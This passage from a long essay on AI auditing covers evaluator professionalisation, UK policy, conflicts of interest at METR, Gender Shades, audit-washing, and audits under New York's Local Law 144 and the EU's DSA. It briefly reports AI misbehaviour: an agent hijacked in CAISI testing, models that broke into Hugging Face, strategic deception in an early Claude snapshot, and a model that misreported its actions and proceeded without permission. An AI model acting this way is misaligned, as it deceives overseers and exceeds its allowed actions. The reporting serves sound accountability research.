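The field is also small. The AI Evaluator Forum had twelve members in autumn 2026, and METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six people. By comparison, the UK's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 employees in 2024. That market includes everything from bias audits to compliance software, so its size gives little idea of how many people can test a frontier model.

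Auditing also takes a wider range of skills than testing. Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the laboratories test models but do not attest that a company has followed its rules, which is what Illinois wants. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to attestation than their argument suggests, though these reviews are recent and few. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says that many evaluations leave out how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary. Some of today's tests grew out of companies' efforts to advertise new models, which may explain the gaps.

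### Fifteen practitioners on certification

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked people in the field what an auditing profession would need. *Going pro?*, their study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and CDT, drew on 15 semi-structured interviews between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees included the heads of ForHumanity, BABL AI and the audit firm Eticas, an auditor from ORCAA and METR's head of policy. Only two of the 15 gave model evaluation as their expertise, although two others stayed anonymous. The results therefore mainly reflect the views of people who audit products, write standards or train auditors.

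The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and an understanding of risk management. They doubted that one person could be expert in all of these, and preferred teams whose members could explain their work to one another. They disagreed about how to apply this knowledge, and several used the word "audit" differently. One interviewee thought the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models, so a certificate in one might be poor evidence of competence in the other.

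Nearly all of them wanted some form of certification or accreditation, but many thought their own organisation should provide it. They also gave several reasons to distrust the result:

- A certificate records what its holder knew at one time, and both the technology and the law may change. American agencies, for example, have since abandoned much of the disparate-impact enforcement that a bias auditor would have studied in 2024.
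- Clients often can't tell a demanding qualification from one that merely looks impressive.
- Experienced auditors may not bother to get certified, so a certificate could end up identifying beginners.
- Someone with a general certificate may wrongly assume that it equips them to approve a medical or financial system.

The interviewees complained that ISO/IEC 42001 rewards paperwork. One said a company could meet some of its criteria by doing either very little or an enormous amount. Another feared that demanding rules would let the largest firms dominate the market, and thought this had mostly happened with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

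Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates. An auditor would learn a common core and then qualify separately in areas such as technical testing or a particular sector. Privacy specialists already do this, starting with a general certificate and adding one for health care if they need it. Modules would reduce the danger of overconfidence, and a certifier could replace an outdated one without rewriting the rest. They would not settle what a module on frontier models should cover, because the methods are still in dispute.

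### Why the UK chose to certify people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of AI audits and similar services.

| Route | Who or what gains approval | Main attraction | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individuals, through certification or registration | Clients can see that a firm employs people with suitable skills | Training is patchy, and the profession's boundaries are unclear |
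| Process certification | A method, such as a way of doing a bias audit | Services become more consistent between firms | Methods are still changing, and certification can be slow and expensive |
| Accreditation | A firm | Clients get a recognised mark of quality | Few suitable standards exist, and firms offer very different services |

The government thought professionalisation had the most potential in the near term. It worried that certifying methods now "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist", and that a firm with a certified method would find it harder to adopt a better one. It also cited cybersecurity, where certifying a product, process or system under one international scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost.

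Professionalisation only partly avoids the problem of immature methods, because someone still has to decide what a competent auditor should know. But a qualified person can learn a new technique in a week, whereas a firm may need fresh approval to change a certified process. The government also judged it premature to create a regulated body immediately. It planned to convene a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need. Certification or registration would come later, possibly starting with auditors. Beginning with ethics is sensible because people who disagree about how to test a model can still agree that an auditor should not hide a conflict of interest.

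The roadmap is also an industrial policy. Ministers hope the UK assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Growth would not necessarily make assurance providers more competent, and the government itself cites a report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

### The September 2026 attacks on evaluators

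Specialist laboratories have no professional body to settle complaints about their members, and this became a political problem in September 2026. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would be policing.

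Their main example was METR's investigation of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. Others in the field said that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

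METR's reply about timing answers part of the complaint, but an outsider could still ask when the talks about the board seat began. The field's small size, also offered as a defence, explains why such ties are common but does not make them harmless. But the critics identified no error in METR's investigation, and a link to effective altruism does not show that someone is bad at testing models. A professional body could have applied a published rule on spouses and recent employers. Without one, METR and its critics had to argue the matter in public.

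The alternatives people proposed that month also had problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models, which would supply plenty of expertise but give the job to direct competitors. A former adviser to President Trump nominated the programmer John Carmack. One White House official said the companies themselves had the most expertise. That may well be true, but it is no reason to trust them to report their own failures.

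Accounting firms may have these ties too. People from Anthropic founded AIUC, according to a Schellman release. KPMG has had one of its AI agents certified to AIUC-1 and is joining the group of security leaders who help shape the standard.

### Who gains from professional rules

Several of the people asking for such rules would profit from them. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, and her article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. The Malackowskis, who want a full assurance profession, co-founded an AI assurance company. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announces a joint paper with the AICPA and calls accountants "uniquely positioned" to help. Deloitte, EY and PwC are developing AI assurance services, which Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* describes as a significant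 new source of revenue.

Another auditor's commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), openly makes the commercial argument that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The Gujarat experiment suggests this danger is real when clients choose their own auditors. But rules that protect careful auditors could also shut out competent rivals. A small laboratory could easily meet a duty to disclose conflicts, whereas a rule that only accredited accounting firms may sign an audit would exclude METR, however skilled it is.

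Opponents of mandatory audits have a commercial interest too. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators in May that companies could not hire auditors because neither the auditors nor the standards they would apply existed, and asked them to remove the audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak because the audits do not begin until 2028, which leaves time to prepare.

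NetChoice was right that recognised standards were lacking, but a profession might never appear if its services are not required until it does. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on audit certification, wanted a mandatory date because it would push people to build the field. There is also a precedent for a laboratory starting work before any settled profession exists. Malackowski and Malackowski recall that an insurance investigator opened what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products that were causing fires.

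### Sharing the work

Desai argues that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither group can automatically assess everything. An accounting firm could therefore lead an audit and commission a laboratory to run the tests, as the accountants' own standard allows. But the firm would need someone who can judge the laboratory's tests. If every firm relied on the same few laboratories, experts would still be scarce and tied to the industry.

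A bias audit needs a different team, which might include a statistician to calculate the ratios, an employment lawyer to interpret them, and someone who knows how recruiters use the software.

### Knowing how harm happens

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that "you cannot code for a world you don't understand". They give the example of sociologists who study bias in housing markets and could use that knowledge to design fairness tests for software that allocates homes. Frontier evaluators also accept that they need subject expertise for the risks they assess, since judging whether a model's laboratory instructions would work requires knowledge of biology.

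Accountability researchers often also count lived experience, meaning first-hand knowledge of being subject to a system, as a form of competence. The residents who carried out community self-surveys in the 1940s had no audit qualification, but they knew where they had faced discrimination. An auditor of a video-interview product could pay deaf applicants to help choose what to test, such as whether the software works with a sign-language interpreter on screen. The applicants could then try the product with their usual equipment, and later tell the auditor whether a proposed repair would help.

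A few participants can show that a failure happens, but not how often, so the auditor would still need data on outcomes. A deaf applicant also cannot speak for a blind one. Research by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute nevertheless found that AI auditors must be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. An examination cannot certify lived experience, but it could test whether an auditor knows when to consult people who have it.

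## Whom an audit is for

An audit protects people only if its findings reach someone with the power and a reason to act. A deaf applicant who helps to test a video-interview product may never see the auditor's report. The employer or the vendor usually commissions the audit, reads it first and decides whether to change anything. Under New York's bias-audit law, which aims to protect applicants, the employer commissions the audit, anyone can read the published ratios, and the employer or its vendor can act on them. When METR tested GPT-5, the public could read the conclusion, but only OpenAI could have held the model back.

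### From a finding to a change

People can complain, appeal or sue over a system's decision only if they know the system was used. An audit report useful to them names the product and the organisation using it, states which groups did worse and when, and explains how to challenge a decision. A single ratio for a whole product can hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics, so an applicant learns little from it about the job she wanted. Few people can afford to bring a case alone, so campaigners often do it for them. Birhane and colleagues recount how the ACLU won an injunction in Idaho that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities.

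Regulators and courts can order a change or impose a penalty. They need findings they can compare with a legal standard, enough detail about data and methods for the other side's expert to repeat the work, and an auditor willing to answer questions about it.

Customers can refuse to buy a product, and insurers can refuse to cover it or charge more for the risk. Both need to know which version and settings the auditor tested and under what conditions the conclusion holds. Insurers also need an estimate of how often the product will fail and what each failure will cost. Customers and insurers may still overlook harms that seldom lead to lawsuits.

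A developer's board can stop a release or pay for a repair, so it needs to know what caused any fault the audit finds, how engineers can reproduce it, who must fix it and by when. Some of these details can't go into a public report, because instructions for getting past a safety filter would help attackers as much as engineers. An auditor may therefore have to write a full report for the board and a shorter one for the public, who must trust that the shorter one is fair.

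The public has the least direct power over a product. People can put pressure on a company through the press, their elected representatives or its competitors, but to do so they need an audit that names the companies and compares them in terms they can understand.

### What changed after *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, a copy of the paper with the companies' names removed. They published the names in February 2018.

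*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first study had all released new versions within seven months of that audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
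|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

Naming several competitors at once probably helped, since none of them would want to be the last to improve. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their updates, which is better evidence of its influence than the timing alone. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence because nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have improved too. The five companies were also chosen for different reasons, so the comparison was not an experiment. Buolamwini worked on both studies.

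The improvement was narrow. After IBM's update, its product still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women. IBM reported about 3.5% from its own version of the test, but counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later tested 189 algorithms, a majority of the industry, on the different task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

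The repairs could also harm people. To make its products more accurate, IBM collected a more varied set of faces from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the consent of the people pictured. A more accurate product can also make police surveillance more effective, so a lower error rate doesn't help people who object to the surveillance itself.

Some later changes went further. IBM has stopped making face-recognition software, and Microsoft announced it would retire its tool for guessing gender, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which Buolamwini founded, also notes that after the murder of George Floyd, amid growing opposition to surveillance, companies promised to limit sales to police. The audit gave campaigners evidence, but it was one of several causes of these changes.

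### How often audits lead to anything

*Gender Shades* is atypical. Birhane and colleagues looked for documented effects of audits by seven types of auditor, and counted even media coverage as an effect.

| Type of auditor | Effects they found |
|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear; some media coverage and occasional reforms to a product |
| Journalists | Regulatory action, lawsuits, reforms, and new research |
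| Civil-society groups | Successful lawsuits, moratoriums and abandoned systems |
| Government bodies | Fines and new standards |
| Law firms | Reversed decisions and forced disclosure when acting for people harmed; little public evidence when acting for companies |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear; some influence on policy |
| Companies publishing audits of themselves | Reforms and promises of reform |

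They judged journalists' audits the most effective. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department made Facebook stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. The investigations also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients. Consultancies' audits achieved less. HireVue made some changes after ORCAA's review, including ending facial analysis, but announced them only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

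The review can't show how often each type of auditor succeeds, because the news organisations it examined were two of the most prominent. Many commercial audits are also confidential, so their effects may be invisible. The review is more useful for explaining why some audits work. Birhane and colleagues think that an auditor's aims, choice of target and publicity matter more than the auditor's profession or whether the audit happens before or after release. An academic can name a company and demand a particular change, as journalists do, but only 14% of the abstracts of academic product audits used the word "accountability".

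Auditors themselves report similar problems. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing or closely related work. They interviewed ten leading practitioners and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 said it was critical, but only two linked to a method that showed evidence of doing so. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their work, seven provided some documentation and four provided results. Several said that client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more, so the figures understate how much work exists. Still, a rejected applicant can't use a confidential report. Among all respondents, 82% thought the law should require auditors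 to disclose at least their key results.

Even the clients often did not act on auditors' recommendations. Four-fifths of the auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make, and 28 of 43 could not get a commitment to fix problems within a set time. Some companies preferred not to look for problems. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing company, told the researchers that many legal teams believe a company has some protection if it doesn't know how much its models discriminate.

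These figures predate New York's audit requirement, which began in 2023. Most respondents were American, and the sample of auditors is small. But the survey shows that the person who finds a fault usually has no authority over the person who could repair it, a practical obstacle that a better test can't remove.

### How frontier audits might reduce risk

Frontier evaluators have the same problem, and Apollo Research acknowledges it. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes a causal chain from a company's decisions, through training and security, to what an AI system can do in the world. Auditors could intervene at several points by testing the system, reviewing plans for its training or deployment, checking security, or examining the institutions that control it.

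Most directly, a developer learns that a model is dangerous before releasing it to the public or connecting it to other systems. Apollo also expects reliable tests to turn alignment from a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. A developer could try a training method, test whether the model still deceives people, and try again, whereas without tests it might discover the model's dangerous goals only when the model causes a disaster. A convincing demonstration might also persuade policymakers to act, and a delayed release would give researchers more time.

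However, auditors could only make recommendations, and developers decided whether to follow them. Apollo wants regulators to choose the auditors and to be able to stop a release on an auditor's advice. It also warns that developers might do less safety work because they expect auditors to catch their mistakes, and then use the audit as a legal defense after an accident. Apollo lists making AI a safer investment as one benefit of audits, but this could work against the other benefits by drawing more money into building AI.

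There is good evidence that outside tests have changed safeguards. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. At first CAISI thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

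The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse from May 2025, before and during the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It had prototypes of the safeguards and could read the reasoning of the models that monitored users. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI retrained some filters and closed gaps that let harmful material through unchecked. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises similar work at Anthropic, which changed the design of its filters in response to the two government institutes' findings.

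In these cases the main readers were the developer's engineers, who had detailed findings and an obvious reason to act on them. The public learned about the work later, mostly from the companies, and had no full list of findings with which to check whether the companies had fixed everything.

There is much less evidence that an outside evaluator has changed a release decision. In 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 (Fortune, 2025). Apollo had found that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. According to Quartz, Apollo tested a snapshot that predated the final version's mitigations. Anthropic did not release that snapshot, but developers rarely release early versions, so Apollo's advice may not have affected the decision. A contributor to the forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on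 its safety commitments* thought it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final model. A second test would have shown whether the mitigations had worked.

Some developers have since held models back on their own judgement. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. In November Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against hacking (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Its chief executive said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January, so the company judges its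 own progress.

### Audit-washing

An audit can also help a company without helping anyone else. Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system or company look more trustworthy than the evidence supports. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing and gives Google as an example. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Google to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. One assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google's services during the period it covered. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard.

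Pymetrics paid for an audit that several of its employees co-wrote, then advertised it as a "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter. The study described its methods and results in full, so the label was more misleading than the work.

Meta's civil-rights audit is a harder case. The company, then called Facebook, commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil-rights groups, and a former ACLU official led it. The scathing 89-page final report, published in 2020, described the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump as one of several "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that the company would not make every change the auditors wanted. The German Marshall Fund treats the case as a warning about audits that have no way to enforce their findings. The lead auditor later defended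 the work, saying it had produced important, tangible results.

Factory audits suggest what can happen when reports mainly serve the client. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* concludes that the audit firms it examined did more to delay remedies for workers than to provide them, partly because auditors undermined workers' testimony.

The usual reply is that better rules can prevent audit-washing. The German Marshall Fund wants clear standards and a clear account of who conducts the audit, what it covers and why. Apollo recommends careful wording and perhaps licences for auditors. Clear standards would have helped with Google's assessment, but less so at Meta, where the auditors openly criticised the company and it remained free to ignore them. An audit like Meta's needs a deadline for the company to respond and an outside party that can penalise it for failing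 to act.

### Do audits displace firmer rules?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, has a more basic objection, which is that policymakers now rely on audits, impact assessments and access to data in place of rules that would forbid certain practices or limit companies' power. Companies can pay for these procedures and carry on as before. Auditors also tend to take a system's purpose for granted, without asking whether the system would be just even if it worked perfectly.

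AI Now also argues that audits shift work from companies to people with far fewer resources. A law that gives researchers access to data works only if enough of them have the time, money and skill to find the harm. Involving affected communities, a common remedy, may put even more work on people a product has already hurt, and their participation may lend the product legitimacy without giving them any control over it.

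The point about burden is persuasive. Companies could pay participants and fund independent researchers through a levy, but a rejected applicant would still spend her time on a problem she did not create. Requiring companies to prove their products are fair before selling them would shift that work to the companies, which have the money to do it.

The evidence that audits displace firmer rules is weaker. AI Now quotes a US Chamber of Commerce official who opposed prescriptive regulation and supported voluntary frameworks. This is good evidence of what industry prefers, but not that legislators would have passed stricter laws if nobody had proposed audits. In some cases audits have led to firmer action. Campaigners cited *Gender Shades* when they urged Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police, and the lawsuit in Idaho stopped the cuts. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues,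 respondents ranked compulsory audits first among 13 options for regulation, but 86% also wanted both vendors and their clients to be responsible for harm, so most evidently did not see audits as a substitute for liability.

AI Now looks more favourably on inspections with a narrow legal purpose, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of Trivago, a travel website. The regulator examined the site's algorithms to find out whether the company had broken a particular law. The objection therefore applies mainly to audits whose terms the company sets and whose results are not binding, as with much of the frontier testing done so far.

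### Possible victims as an affected community

Accountability researchers usually use "affected community" for people already assessed or monitored by a system, such as job applicants or welfare claimants. These people can describe what happened to them, and some have organisations that speak for them. The possible victims of an AI-assisted pandemic could be almost anyone, including people not yet born, and they have no shared experience to report.

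They do have the same basic claim to be heard, because other people's decisions expose them to harm and they have little say in those decisions. Some of them can also be identified more specifically than as "the public". A cyberattack on hospitals would endanger patients on ventilators first, and a new disease would reach nurses before most office workers. Evaluators could ask hospital staff which systems they can't do without and how long they could manage if those systems failed. The answers would help evaluators judge how much damage a given hacking ability could do.

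But if the term "affected community" covers everyone, a developer could poll the general public and claim to have consulted that community while ignoring people its products already harm. An audit plan could guard against this by naming the groups exposed to each risk, including those already harmed.

The public did not choose METR or Apollo and can't dismiss them, so good intentions alone don't make these evaluators representatives of future victims. A representative would need a mandate, access to confidential findings, a duty to report back, and some power, such as the right to demand an answer before a release or to challenge the release in court. An elected legislature has the clearest mandate, but people who can't vote for it would also die in a pandemic. A randomly chosen panel could include people from many countries but not future generations, so someone would have to be appointed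 to argue for them.

Such a panel could help decide how much risk is acceptable and in return for what, though it would have little to add to the design of a biological test. Developers now largely make these decisions about risk themselves. The panel's members would not all agree. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a higher risk of catastrophe for faster medical research than a parent of young children would.

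## How laws on automated decisions define an audit

A legislature that makes audits compulsory has to decide what the auditor examines, who may do the work, which criteria apply, what access the auditor gets, what becomes public and what happens after the audit. Three laws on automated systems differ widely on these points. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of hiring tools. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes hiring software.

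| | Local Law 144 | DSA, Article 37 | AI Act, for hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A hiring or promotion tool | A platform's compliance with the DSA | An AI system, before it goes on sale |
| Auditor | An outsider whom the employer or vendor chooses | An outside firm that the platform chooses | The developer itself |
| Criteria | Impact ratios, with no passing score | The platform's legal duties | Legal requirements for high-risk systems |
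| Access | Selection or scoring data | Data, premises and answers from staff | The developer's own files |
| Publication | A summary of the results | The report, minus confidential parts | A database entry, but not the assessment |
| Consequence of a bad result | None under this law | The platform must act or explain why not, and the European Commission can fine it for breaches | The developer may not sell the system |

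Colorado passed a fourth law in 2024, but replaced it in May 2026 with one that requires no audit.

### New York's bias audit

Local Law 144 covers any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques and substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that the law applies to screening as well as to the final choice. But a tool that searches a bank of résumés or decides whom to invite to apply needs no audit, because the people it assesses have not yet applied for a particular job.

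The auditor must be impartial, which rules out anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either, or has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. An engineer who helped build the tool can't audit it even after leaving the vendor. The city is stricter here than the frontier evaluators' AEF-1, which covers only current jobs. But the department doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product if an independent auditor does it.

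If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). This second comparison can miss disparities in how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning no disparity, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men.

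The auditor normally uses records of real hiring. If an employer has too few, the auditor may pool records from several employers, even for different kinds of job, or use test data. The department has set no requirements for test data. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on data about other companies' applicants. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and may not infer the race or sex of people who did not state it. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

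The employer must post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. An employer faces penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day for skipping the audit or the notice, but none under this law for publishing a poor ratio. The department refers employers to anti-discrimination law to determine whether they must act on such a ratio.

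### Why silence is hard to interpret

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these disclosures as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are less informative about warehouses or restaurants.

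The study can't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gave a résumé-ranking product's output no more weight than an interview would need no audit, while another employer using the same product might need one. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone.

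An employer that has posted nothing may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

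Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers did post were below 0.8. Perhaps the tools were fair, but employers also have a reason to hide bad results, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. A companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Some interviewees thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors have some interest in saying that bias is common, because they sell a remedy for it, but they are also among the few people who have seen the unpublished results.

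Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers or auditors had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures.

Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and also selects 30 of another 100 people whose sex is unknown. If half of those 100 were women and all 30 selected from that group were men, the true ratio would be about 0.56. That is the worst case for an even split, but the auditor can't rule it out and isn't allowed to estimate the missing data. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools' ratios could often be below 0.8 after allowing for such gaps. Eticas, an audit firm that built software to automate these audits, also lists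 data reliability among the law's problems in its own account, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective" after reviewing the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer who had allegedly broken the law.

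The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the department had missed these potential violations among employers that at least appeared to be trying to comply.

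The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had mainly answered complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. This is a serious gap because applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, so an employer that ignores the law and posts no notice is unlikely to attract a complaint.

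Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that it may act without a complaint, though it rarely does. The department may soon test the Comptroller's reading. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. The city has also given the department more money and staff.

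### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must undergo an independent audit every year at its own expense, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as explaining how it recommends content, not showing children ads based on profiling, and assessing "systemic risks" to society.

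Article 37 covers independence in more detail than New York's law. An auditor can't have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any in the following 12. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor then gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion, with recommendations unless the opinion is "positive". The platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or justify not following them, and must later publish the report without its confidential parts.

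Of the three laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to the accountants' idea of an audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first auditors followed ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard. But the Act's criteria are loose. For instance, it requires platforms to use "plain and intelligible language" without defining it, so platforms and auditors developed their own interpretations. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) notes that some audit reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves.

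KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 services in the second year of audits. One received a positive overall opinion, one a positive opinion with comments, and 19 a negative opinion, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Yet only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% the year before. The overall opinion is a poor guide to compliance, since a service can receive a negative one while meeting nearly all its duties.

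Auditors also handled similar situations differently. X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations under way. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Readers of those two reports get the least information about the areas of greatest existing concern to the regulator.

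Solarova and colleagues read the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors mostly inspected documents, interviewed managers, watched procedures and repeated some of them. These techniques suit financial accounts better than a recommendation system that responds to each user. A platform's own explanations may also be wrong, which would mislead an auditor who relied on them. The researchers cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

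They propose adding tests with simulated users, similar to the sock-puppet audits Sandvig and colleagues described in 2014. An auditor could set up accounts for fictitious teenagers and record whether the advertisements shown to them followed their interests. The criticism covers only four platforms and three groups of provisions, but Zornetta (2026) examined reports from 19 services and also found that auditors had significant difficulty verifying what platforms disclose about themselves.

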